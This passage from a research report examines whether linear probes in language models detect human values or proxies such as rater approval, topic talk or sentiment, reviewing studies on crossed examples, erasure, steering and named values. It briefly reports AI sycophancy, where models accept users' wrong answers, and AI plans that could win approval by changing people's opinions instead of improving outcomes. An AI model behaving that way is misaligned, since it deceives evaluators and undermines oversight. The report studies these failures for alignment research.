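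The table shows the results, assuming normally distributed noise. Scores from different probes are on different scales, so only the sign matters when comparing rows.

| Probe | Noise variance | Direction | Accuracy | Score for the plumber's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | *u + 1.8w* | 94.3% | −2.6 |
| Corrected for variance | 1 | *u + 1.02w* | 94.6% | −1.05 |
| Approval only | 1 | *w* | 93.0% | −2 |
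| Values only | 1 | *u* | 84.1% | +1 |
| Difference of means | 0.1 | *u + 1.8w* | 95.0% | −2.6 |
| Corrected for variance | 0.1 | *10u + 2.09w* | 99.8% | +5.8 |

At noise variance 1, a probe that reads only approval predicts the "valued" labels better than a probe that reads only values, so anyone who chose the more accurate probe would choose the wrong concept. The corrected probe gets the plumber's case right only when the noise variance is below about 0.29. A researcher who knew that *v* and *r* agree 95% of the time could infer from 99.8% accuracy that the probe was using more than approval, but researchers rarely know how often human values and a proxy agree.

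Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features classify every example perfectly. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. If the correlated feature also separates those nearest examples, giving it some weight increases the margin, so the trained probe uses it. Crossed cases among the nearest examples can prevent this, because there the correlated feature indicates the wrong class. It therefore helps to include crossed cases that are hard to classify, not just obvious ones.

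If the training set instead has equal numbers of all four combinations of *v* and *r*, the average of *r* is zero in both classes, and half the difference of means is exactly *u*. This is a reason to train on crossed examples.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found much the same pattern in real models. Klein trained probes to read whether a restaurant review praises the service, using training reviews in which the food and service ratings agreed 90% of the time. Several probes of Qwen2.5-7B were equally accurate, yet reversing only what a review said about the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between bad and good service. Other equally accurate probes read whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse, and changing the person's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two jobs. Edits that only swapped neutral words for synonyms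 had little effect.

Balanced training removed most of this systematic shift. Klein also tested whether a correlation has to exist in ordinary text for a probe to learn it. Writing in the first person is unrelated to sentiment in natural product reviews, but when Klein built a training set that correlated the two, probes came to rely on first-person writing more than on negation. A values probe could similarly pick up a quirk of one team's dataset that has nothing to do with values or approval elsewhere.

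The calculation above used perpendicular directions, but the directions in real models may not be perpendicular. In the restaurant reviews, the service and food directions had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. If *u* and *w* had a cosine of 0.7, balanced training would still give *u*, but reading an activation along *u* would give *v + 1.4r*. The plumber's repair would then score −0.4, which is wrong again. Correcting for variance helps in this case because it raises the score to about +0.33 at noise variance 1. Balanced data and a suitable probe are therefore both necessary, and researchers still need to test the resulting probe on separate crossed cases.

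Steering does not reveal the error. In the original example, changing an outcome from unvalued to valued adds *2u* to the activation, and changing it from unapproved to approved adds *4w*. Steering by twice the probe direction adds *2u + 3.6w*, which is all of the first change and 90% of the second, so if the model's advice improves, either concept could be responsible.

Ablating the direction has the same problem. On ordinary cases, it shrinks both the values part and the approval part of the activation to less than a tenth of their size, so it would disrupt a model that used only approval about as much as one that used only values.

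### What a convincing test needs

Crossed examples are the most important requirement, and a test needs all four combinations of *v* and *r*. Klein points out that a probe can score perfectly on the conflicting cases alone by detecting the opposite of the unwanted concept. For example, a probe for disapproval would pass every test in which *v* and *r* disagree but fail on nearly all ordinary text.

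Research on lie detection shows how much crossed examples can reveal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth or deception on three models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Most probes separated true from false answers well when the true answers came from a normal assistant and the false ones from a character, but in that setup the instructions alone were enough to tell them apart. When the researchers placed both answers under the same character's instructions, one probe's AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.86 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

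They then built three sets of crossed examples, in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted the character's private belief, or broke an instruction. For the last set, they asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On this set, every older probe scored below 0.4 in Llama 3.3 70B except one that tended to invert true and false. Every older probe failed on at least one of the three sets.

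Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included questions where the model had been told to answer falsely, so that truth and obedience conflicted. It scored 1.0 on all three crossed sets, as they expected, because they had designed the training data to remove those confusions. Its score of 0.976 on the character data with matched instructions is better evidence, because the probe had never trained on that data.

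Passing crossed tests rules out only the proxies that somebody thought to test. In Gemma 4 31B, an older probe was nearly perfect on all three crossed sets but scored 0.171 on the character data. Something those sets did not test for caused the low score, and the researchers have not identified it. A values probe that passed tests for stated values, approval and presentation could likewise be tracking a fourth proxy that nobody had identified.

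Someone also has to check that each example is crossed, preferably someone who does not know the hypothesis. A researcher who expects the sedation to count as "approved but not valued" will tend to read it that way. Independent readers could say what the residents value and, separately, how an inspector would score the home.

Klein used two language models as judges, without telling them which text had been edited or what was supposed to have changed. In the one dataset with human labels, 94% of the edits that both judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits they judged. The judges also rejected half of the correct edits. When two other language models reviewed a sample of accepted edits that added or removed negation, they rated 12% to 22% as faulty. Some of these edits had made an opinion stronger or weaker, so a reading could change for a reason the experimenter had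 not intended. Automated judges are therefore useful as a filter, but people should still check the important cases.

Researchers should match the wording of the examples as closely as possible and repeat the comparison in several wordings. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. These are usually built from the difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that do not. Noël placed the same tasks in 36 combinations of introductory wording. Directions built from different tasks with the same wording were almost identical (cosine 0.9995), but changing the wording reduced the cosine to 0.37. Depending on the wording, bigger models appeared either more or less aware of being tested.

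Noël also built directions that contained no information about testing, and these still reproduced much of the published scores because the two groups of prompts in the standard test set look so different on the surface. A values experiment could fail in the same way if all its "valued" stories described family visits and all its "approved" ones described inspections. Writing both kinds of story about the same home, in the same tone and at the same length, would prevent this.

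Researchers should choose a probe on one set of examples and measure it on another. A model has dozens of layers and there are many ways to fit a probe, so the best result out of hundreds will look good partly by luck. Researchers should also keep near-duplicates in the same set. Klein kept all edited versions of a restaurant review together, so that no probe could score higher because it was trained on a near-copy of a test case.

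Klein also compared two ways of choosing a probe. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score of the service probe that was most accurate on the development data moved by 69% of the class gap when only the food changed. Choosing the probe that did best on conflicting cases, from a list that included probes with the food information removed, reduced this to 34% and lowered accuracy by only 0.007 AUROC. A 34% shift is still too much for anyone who wants to aim a powerful system at "service".

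Finally, changing the suspected concept inside the model should change only the predictions that depend on that concept. In the two-concept example, adding *2u* to the sedation case should change the model's prediction of whether the residents will be glad about their evening, but not its prediction of the inspector's score. Adding *4w* to the plumber's case should raise the predicted grade without changing the model's prediction of how dry the household expects its walls to be.

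In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) ran a two-way test of this sort. They traced which SAE-like features contributed to a probe's score and which to the model's next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing features that fed only the toxicity probe cut its score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing features that fed only the next token changed it every time and hardly affected the probe's score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the next token in a quarter of cases. Lowering a probe's score is therefore not evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the concept. The next token is a narrow measure of behaviour, though, because a concept could affect a later sentence without affecting the next word.

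### Control tasks and concept erasure

The best-known check on probes tests whether a probe is powerful enough to learn any labels it is given. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same kind on random labels, such as an arbitrary part of speech for each distinct word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. Low selectivity suggests the probe may be memorising its labels.

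Even random labels can be learnable from the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74% when words were assigned random parts of speech, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that the method was learning little by itself. When labels are assigned by word, a network that represents which word it is reading already provides most of what a probe needs to predict them.

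Ordinary selectivity also cannot detect a near-miss proxy. In the example with noise variance 1, the corrected probe is 94.6% accurate on "valued" labels and would be about 50% accurate on random ones. The difference is its selectivity, a high score of about 45 points, but a probe that reads only approval would get 43.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves this with a different control. It tests whether probes can pick out the internal states that would help a model reach the right answer. Helpful states are more common early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by reading position. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps any advantage from position and removes everything else. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC in the two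 models.

For human values, researchers could shuffle the "valued" labels among approved cases and, separately, among unapproved ones. The shuffled labels would still agree with approval 95% of the time, so a control probe trained on them would learn to detect approval. It would also use *u* a little, because valued outcomes are usually approved. At noise variance 1, its accuracy would be about 93.6%. The real probe's selectivity would fall from about 45 points to about 1, showing that it achieved little beyond what approval would explain. This control requires approval labels for the same texts, but not edited stories.

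Concept erasure is a form of ablation that tries to remove every trace of a concept, and deleting one probe direction is usually not enough. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores the same fact twice, as *h = (y, y)*. Deleting the first copy disables a probe that was reading it, but a new probe can read the second. Jiang also deleted the probe's direction in small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, and a fresh probe trained on what remained recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. A model whose behavior doesn't change after such a deletion may therefore still depend on the concept.

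Jiang instead keeps finding and deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting the probed directions lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random ones lowered it by less than 0.03. So representations that had looked unused accounted for most of the models' task performance.

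If applied carelessly to human values, this procedure would destroy the distinction it was supposed to test. On ordinary data, any readable trace of approval predicts "valued" better than chance, so the deletions must continue until approval is gone too. In a related result, Kumar and colleagues prove that when a probe mixes a concept with a correlated one, even the first deletion damages the correlated one, and enough deletions can erase everything. They note that this undermines amnesic probing, since any harm to the model may come from losing the correlated concept.

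A useful erasure experiment must therefore check what it kept as well as what it removed. *MANCE* (2026) does this by pairing each concept with a related one that should survive, such as safety with helpfulness, or sycophancy with the model's preference between answers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a successful case using short biographies. After the erasure, three further kinds of probe identified a person's gender at most 3.1 points better than always guessing the more common one, but still identified the profession at least 73% of the time. Trying several kinds of probe matters because one may find traces that another misses.

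Erasing a concept does not always give such clean results. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes erasing negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT, an older language model. These erasures had far more effect than random ones of equal strength, but passed only 8 of 11 checks for whether they specifically affected the intended concept. To test for human values, researchers would fit the erasure on examples with equal numbers of each combination of values and approval, confirm that newly trained probes can still detect approval but not values, and then measure how the model's advice changes.

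### Training classifiers to disagree

Researchers can look for several concepts that fit the labels, instead of asking whether one probe has found the right one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, using a network with several outputs, called heads. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One head could learn the animal and another the background, and both would classify every training photograph correctly. A single labeled photograph of a cow on sand would show which head was right.

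Their method, DivDis, trains the heads with a three-part loss: each head's errors on the labelled examples, the mutual information between the heads' predictions on a set of unlabelled examples, and a penalty that stops a head from giving everything the same label. Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another, so minimizing it makes the predictions as independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because a head could always disagree by reversing another head's answers, and both would then use the same feature.

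In the second stage, someone labels the examples on which the heads differ most, and the researchers keep the head that does best. Lee and colleagues tested this where the misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, so the labelled data gave no help. DivDis with four new labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

For human values, one head might learn *u* and another *w*. The choice of unlabelled texts would matter a lot. If *v* and *r* agree in 95% of the texts, they share about 0.71 of a possible 1 bit of information, so training would push the heads away from the pair the researchers want. *v* and *r* share no information in a set with equal numbers of all four combinations, but researchers would have to find or write many unusual stories to build one. Nobody would need to label the stories at that stage.

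Four labels are also enough for the final choice only if they come from someone who can judge cases like the sedated residents correctly. If DivDis found one head for values and another for approval, and the original inspectors then labeled the sedated residents' case, their answer would select the approval head.

### Answers that do not come from the rater

All of these methods need some crossed cases with a trustworthy answer, and the person whose approval is the suspected proxy cannot provide it. People who know the hidden facts are one source of such answers. One group of inspectors could judge the care home from its brochure, while a second group read the medication records and asked residents about their families. Where the groups disagreed, the first group's verdict would label approval, and the second group's would be the better guide to what residents value. Having the operator label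 the vault footage follows the same idea. The second group can make mistakes too, so a model could still learn "what a well-informed inspector would say" rather than what residents value.

Later outcomes are another source. The plumber's grader could return after a month to see whether the wall was dry, and residents could say how they felt about their evenings once the sedatives had stopped. But outcomes can mislead when the action changes the people who judge it. If a drug left residents permanently content, they would give good reports afterwards. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem for AI plans in general, since changing people's opinions of a result may be easier than improving the result. They suggest having people in one possible future judge another, so that a plan gains nothing by making people in its own future easy to please.

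Harris and colleagues try to avoid the need for better labels. They attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, then ask the trained model to answer for a better evaluator than any described in training. In one experiment, the reward for agreeing with a user's sums depended on how suggestible the evaluator was said to be. After ordinary training, the model accepted 48% of wrong answers. When it was trained with the descriptions and then asked to answer for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, it accepted 22% on average. The method clearly worked in only six of nine training runs.

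In a second experiment, on political bias, the method raised the share of even-handed responses from 50% to 65%. The same model without the biased training scored 82%. Both experiments measured the models' outputs rather than their internal representations, and the researchers could score those outputs because they already knew what a good answer was.

Mallen and colleagues explain that nearly all such experiments have this feature because, in a field where even experts struggle, nobody has the correct answers needed to measure progress. Researchers instead hide information from one group of people, or train a probe only on easy questions, and check the result against answers they already have. Success then shows that a probe can outperform the people who labelled its training data, but only on questions that somebody can already answer.

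Beyond that range, crossed cases may exist, but nobody can label them. Suppose an AI proposes a treatment that will alter residents' minds in ways no doctor understands. People cannot say whether the residents would want it, even with every fact the AI can put into words, and the treatment will have shaped any opinion the residents give later. A probe for human values and a probe for what well-informed people would approve might give opposite results, and no available label could show which was right.

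## Telling one named value from another

Examples are easiest to label when researchers name the values in advance. A reader can usually tell whether a sentence is about courage or equality without knowing any hidden facts, so the problem of the uninformed care home inspector matters less here. Several teams have looked for directions that represent particular named values, mostly taken from lists in psychology.

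### Two lists from psychology

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. People who value benevolence (the welfare of those close to them) also tend to value universalism (justice, tolerance and the protection of nature), while self-direction conflicts with conformity. Schwartz found this pattern in questionnaire answers, so the circle describes the values people say they hold.

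According to moral foundations theory, people judge right and wrong by several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Care and fairness are the "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are the "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. A rival theory reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm.

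Schwartz's list contains things a person might care about, and the foundations are grounds for condemning an act, so neither list defines human values in this report's sense. Still, a model that couldn't tell benevolence from universalism probably couldn't tell what people value from what they say they value.

### Probes for ten values

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes for ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated sentences. A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. They trained a linear probe on 720 of the 800 explanations to predict these scores from the activations at one layer, and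 repeated the procedure in six open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

They then ran each probe on three kinds of text covering all ten values: abstract explanations like those in the training set, stories about events, and a model's written reasoning about a situation. In all six models and for all three kinds of text, probes responded more strongly to texts about their own value than to texts about the others. Three stronger models, including GPT-5.2, also rated the stories, and their ratings agreed well with the probe scores.

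The result for stories is the most informative, because the probes were never trained on stories. In one example, children find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, and the word "curiosity" never appears. But other stories contain the value's name, including one about a scientist whose work was "sustained not by courage" but by ego. The instructions for the training sentences required the name, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting the word and its near-synonyms.

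Zhang and colleagues also steered the models along the probe directions. While a model read a story, they added the direction for a value, then asked whether the story was related to that value. Stronger steering produced more "yes" answers, and steering the opposite way produced fewer. Steering also moved choices in two-option dilemmas towards the action that reflected the value. But when the models read abstract explanations, the average answer stayed near 50% at every steering strength.

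Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors in the model. They also offer a simpler explanation, that nearly all the abstract passages were either clearly related to the value or clearly unrelated. They had removed such clear-cut cases from the other two tests. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of a "yes". A story with a 50% chance of a "yes" would rise to 88%, but a passage with a 0.25% chance would rise only to about 1.8%. Steering the same concept by the same amount would appear to have a strong effect in one test and none in the other, so the null result is weak evidence about how models store abstract values.

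The steered answers suggest that the directions measure how much a text brings a value to mind, whether its characters honour that value or betray it. With the courage direction added, Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on the egotistical scientist from "no" to "yes", reasoning that the text mentions courage to contrast it with ego. In another story, a critic praises a mediocre novel to get early access to future books. Steering towards integrity made the model call this story related to integrity, because the critic had compromised it.

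### Whether the directions form Schwartz's circle

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether the directions for compatible values lie closer together than the directions for conflicting ones. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which for two vectors *a* and *b* is

*cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖‖b‖)*

The score runs from 1 for identical directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to −1 for opposite ones, whatever the vectors' lengths.

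The team used a version of Schwartz's circle with 20 values, each 18° from the next. For two values *k* steps apart, the circle predicts a cosine of *cos(18k°)*, which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The 20 values form 190 pairs, so the team could check whether the measured cosines fell in the predicted order.

Abootorabi and colleagues' dataset has about 26,400 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it. Nearly all come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. The simplest of the seven steering methods they compared takes 200 of these examples for a value and subtracts the average activation for the neutral answers from the average for the value-expressing ones. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between the measured and predicted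 cosines was 0.46 for this method and 0.51 for one based on SAE features, where 1 would be a perfect match. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.42 respectively. The circle is visible, but even the best correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. They did not expect a perfect match, since human questionnaire data also fit the circle only approximately.

The reported *p*-values, as low as 10⁻¹³, overstate the certainty because the test treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they come from only 20 directions. Repeating the measurement gives better evidence. The simplest method's correlation in Qwen was 0.44 on new examples and 0.46 after a model paraphrased every question and answer. It also rose with model size, from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an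 assistant, reduced it to 0.24.

One weakness is that an argument can carry several labels. If many arguments are labeled as both benevolence and universalism, the two directions are partly averages of the same texts, which makes them look alike. The team repeated the analysis on a set in which about half the examples had a single label, and the correlation in Qwen fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The correlation for the model's unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may explain some of the drop.

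A vector can make a model choose the benevolent answer without being the model's direction for benevolence, which matters for any plan to retarget a model's search. Three of the seven steering methods adjust a vector until the model gives the desired answers, without requiring the vector to match any difference in the model's activations. In Qwen, these methods raised the share of value-aligned answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, not far below the 9.4 to 11.7 points for the other four. Yet their vectors almost entirely failed to reflect the circle, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.12. Steering towards one value with these vectors also had less predictable effects on other values, whereas the other four methods tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones.

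### Acting for a value or against it

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) studied twelve values that the Chinese government promotes, including harmony, equality, rule of law, patriotism and friendliness. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote dilemmas on topics taken from the *People's Daily*, each with one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it for something else. Two trained students reviewed 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. Translation into five more languages brought the total to 86,400.

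The direction for each value is the average activation for options that uphold it minus the average for options that sacrifice it. On new dilemmas, these directions separated the two kinds of option with an average accuracy of 0.84, ranging from 0.75 to 0.92 across the twelve values. The team then steered four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and asked them, in four languages, how much the upholding option resembled what they would choose. Agreement rose by an average of 5.87 points on a 100-point scale, though most scores started above 80 and had limited room to rise.

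Directions learned from the Chinese text also raised agreement in the other five languages, so they can't simply be detecting particular Chinese words. The models' own choices were less consistent across languages. In a dilemma about a county that could build resorts but harm wildlife by doing so, Mistral-7B rated the pro-development option, labelled "freedom", 0 out of 4 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

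Unlike the probes in *BACH-V*, these directions distinguish honouring a value from betraying it. But the accuracy test compares options within one value at a time, so it does not show whether the direction for equality differs from the direction for justice. The options that sacrifice a value represent things such as nepotism, abuse of power and envy, so a single direction for "the decent thing to do" could pass all twelve tests. The next section covers how moral goodness differs from other kinds of good.

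### Moral foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They took a standard set of one-sentence scenarios in which somebody violates a moral foundation and had a model expand it to more than 200 per foundation. Human experts reviewed the additions. They also built a set in which somebody only breaks a social convention. For each foundation, they subtracted the average activation for the convention scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios, which gives a direction that should not respond to rule-breaking in general. The sets had similar sentence lengths, and a word-based sentiment score showed no consistent difference between the moral and conventional scenarios.

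The team tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, the posts scored above the social-norm baseline, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. These gaps are modest: if the scores are normally distributed, even a gap of 0.71 means that a random post about the foundation outscores a random baseline text only about 69% of the time. The figures are somewhat inflated because the team reported each combination at the layer where the gap was largest.

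Steering worked more reliably. Yu and colleagues gave 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters a questionnaire about moral views, and steered them along each foundation's direction. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers about that foundation rose or fell nearly in proportion to the steering strength. Again, the team had picked the layer that responded best. In four models they also steered with ten SAE features per foundation, which had a larger effect than the full direction in 17 of 20 cases. Some of these features were narrower than the foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress.

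These results show that models have directions related to each foundation, but not how those directions relate to each other. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines those relationships in three open models, mainly OLMo-2 1B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar topic, length and grammar. Six separate probes learned to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones. Each reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, though on very small test sets.

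The directions of the six moral probes had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way on non-moral contrasts, such as past versus present tense or formal versus informal style, and their average pairwise cosine was 0.013. The moral directions therefore have something in common that the non-moral ones lack.

A simple model shows how much. Suppose each foundation's direction combines a shared unit vector *g* with its own unit vector *sᵢ*, where all of these vectors are perpendicular to one another:

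*wᵢ = √c·g + √(1 − c)·sᵢ*

The cosine between any two foundations is then exactly *c*. With *c* = 0.26, the shared part makes up 26% of each direction's squared length and the foundation's own part the other 74%, and any two directions are about 75° apart. This is strong evidence against a single "moral" detector that serves all six foundations, which would give cosines near 1.

It does not show what *g* stands for. Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional sentences with no moral content, which would settle whether *g* reflects emotion. The choice of neutral sentences has a large effect too. When six non-moral probes all used the same pool of neutral sentences, instead of a matched neutral sentence for each example, their average cosine similarity rose to 0.53, twice that of the moral probes.

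A shared component may also be what someone looking for human values wants. If a model had a general direction for "somebody cares about this", it would probably appear as a component common to benevolence, tradition, achievement and the rest. *Steering Geometry* cannot reveal such a component, because it subtracts the average of all 20 directions from each one before comparing them. The subtraction had a good reason, since people wrote most of the value-expressing answers and a model wrote most of the neutral ones, and subtracting the average also removes whatever that difference adds to every direction.

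The two studies disagree about whether the foundations fall into individualizing and binding groups. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their analysis on moral foundations and found that, with the simplest method, cosines were about 0.10 higher within groups than across them. Reblitz-Richardson found no such grouping, and care most often paired with sanctity, which belongs to the other group. Six directions are too few to settle the question. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have given a *p*-value below 0.10. Abootorabi and colleagues split their six foundations into groups of two and four, which allows 15 splits and a minimum *p*-value of about 0.07.

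A further check by Reblitz-Richardson gives less reason to trust the names given to these directions. Reblitz-Richardson derived a second set of directions in OLMo-2 7B from the standard moral scenarios, using five scenarios per foundation. The cosine between the original and new directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 across the six foundations, and was 0.19 for care. By the same method, directions for *different* foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41. The original care direction was thus more like the original directions for other foundations than like the new care direction. Part of this mismatch arises because five scenarios produce a noisy direction. The mismatch also fits Noël's finding that directions for test awareness depend heavily on the wording of the prompts.

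### What the labels record

These studies show that models of modest size can separate closely related values when the labels separate them. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group the moral sentences by their activations alone, without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, scoring 0.032 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The activations contained the distinctions, but the sentences differed mainly in other ways.

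If a probe's training labels record what a text is about, the probe will learn to detect topics, so a probe for "benevolence" may respond to discussion of benevolence whether or not anyone in the text is benevolent or cares about being so. Finding Schwartz's circle in a model does not rule this out. People who argue from benevolence probably often argue from universalism too, so a model that had learned only which values people mention together could reproduce much of the circle. Steering along a direction that represents only discussion of a value could also change a model's answers to a questionnaire, since the questions also discuss values.

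The table lists what each study's directions separate, and the control that comes closest to ruling out mere talk.

| Study | What each direction separates | Closest control |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Text about a value from unrelated text | None; the training sentences had to name the value |
| Abootorabi and colleagues | An answer that expresses a value from a neutral answer | Paraphrasing every question and answer |
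| Xu and colleagues | Upholding a value from sacrificing it | Both options belong to the same dilemma |
| Yu and colleagues | Violating a moral foundation from breaking a convention | The convention scenarios, with checks on length and sentiment |
| Reblitz-Richardson | A moral sentence from a neutral one | Matching for topic, length and grammar |

Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps the subject, so it rules out a detector of particular phrases but not a detector of talk about benevolence. Matching each pair for topic rules out more, but only the moral sentence raises a moral issue. The dilemmas of Xu and colleagues come closest to solving this problem, because both options are about the same conflict and differ in which side the person takes. However, as noted above, a single direction for decent behaviour could explain all twelve results. No study in the table varied talk about a value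 independently of commitment to it.

A test of whether a probe detects benevolence or only talk about it would not be hard to build. It could describe four nurses in a care home. The first speaks warmly of kindness to every visitor but ignores the residents' call bells. The second never mentions kindness but sits up all night with a frightened resident. The third talks about kindness and acts kindly, and the fourth does neither. A probe that detects talk would score the first nurse above the second, while a probe that detects benevolence would score the second above the first. To check that the probe hasn't just found a general direction for decency, the researchers would need a matching set of examples for a neighbouring value, such as fairness in sharing out the night shifts. A benevolence probe should respond much less to that set.

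Even a probe that passed would measure benevolence, not what the residents value. Suppose a nurse sedates the residents out of kindness, believing they need the rest. The nurse's motive should score high for benevolence, but the residents would still rather be awake when their families arrive.

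## What people value and what text presents as good

A skilled writer could make that nurse's medicine round sound like a treat. The residents would still miss their families, but the text would present the evening as good. A language model could easily learn what text presents as good instead of what people value, because it learns from text and writers usually present the things people value as good.

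A text can present something as good in at least four ways. Suppose each invented sentence in the table follows a paragraph explaining that the residents want to be awake when their families visit. In every case, the sedation then goes against what the residents value.

| How the text presents the sedation as good | Example |
|---|---|
| Pleasant tone | Soft lamps glowed and a waltz played while the nurse handed round the sedatives. |
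| Evaluative words | Our excellent, award-winning evening programme is a sedative at six. |
| A narrator's approval | They begged to stay awake for their children, I drugged them, and I would do it again. |
| Goodness of another kind | The sedation rota is cheap, punctual and free of spelling mistakes. |

These properties can also occur separately. The third sentence is ugly in tone and contains no praise, but its narrator approves of what happened. The fourth lists real merits that don't benefit the residents. A test also needs the opposite case, such as a grim description of a nurse cleaning a foul-smelling, infected wound for a patient who very much wants it done.

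### Whether sentiment already measures human values

On one optimistic view, researchers have already found a model's concept of human values, and it is sentiment, meaning whether a passage is positive or negative. Sentiment is easy to read from even very small language models. People are pleased when a situation suits what they care about and complain when it doesn't, so on this view a sentiment reading would directly measure how well the situation fits human values.

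There is good evidence that sentiment is easy to find. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used 14 models' average activations for different emotions to look for a direction for valence, the positive or negative quality of a feeling. In all six sizes of Qwen3 and in Mistral-7B, the direction correlated above 0.85 with a behavioural measure of valence, though three older small models showed no detectable direction. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two other open models.

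Steering along such directions changes the tone of what a model writes. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated text from a model steered towards joy or towards anger. None of them rated an anger text above the middle of the valence scale or a joy text below it. The anger texts were also close to incoherent, so steering had changed more than their tone. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) separated valence from arousal, the intensity of a feeling, and found that steering arousal hardly changed how positive the text was. Steering in the space of these two directions also changed how often models refused requests. A researcher who steers along a supposed values direction and sees more refusals may therefore have changed only the tone.

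However, sentiment is encoded in more than one direction. *A Shared Valence Axis* removed the valence direction from Qwen3-4B and trained a new sentiment probe on what was left. The new probe's AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.909 before the removal. As in Jiang's experiments, deleting a single direction left the concept readable.

The claim that sentiment is a measure of fit with human values is much weaker. One problem is that people in the same passage can feel differently. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories in which a character feels each one. The directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, and did not by themselves track how any particular character felt. If a manager is delighted by the quiet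 corridors, a "happy" direction could be active while the residents are losing their visits. The model can still use earlier text to work out who feels what, but a probe that reads one direction at one point does not.

A text's sentiment can also be about something other than the events it describes. A glowing review of a film about a massacre is positive because the reviewer liked the film. People are also often pleased by things they would reject if they knew more, like the sedative that the resident mistakes for a vitamin.

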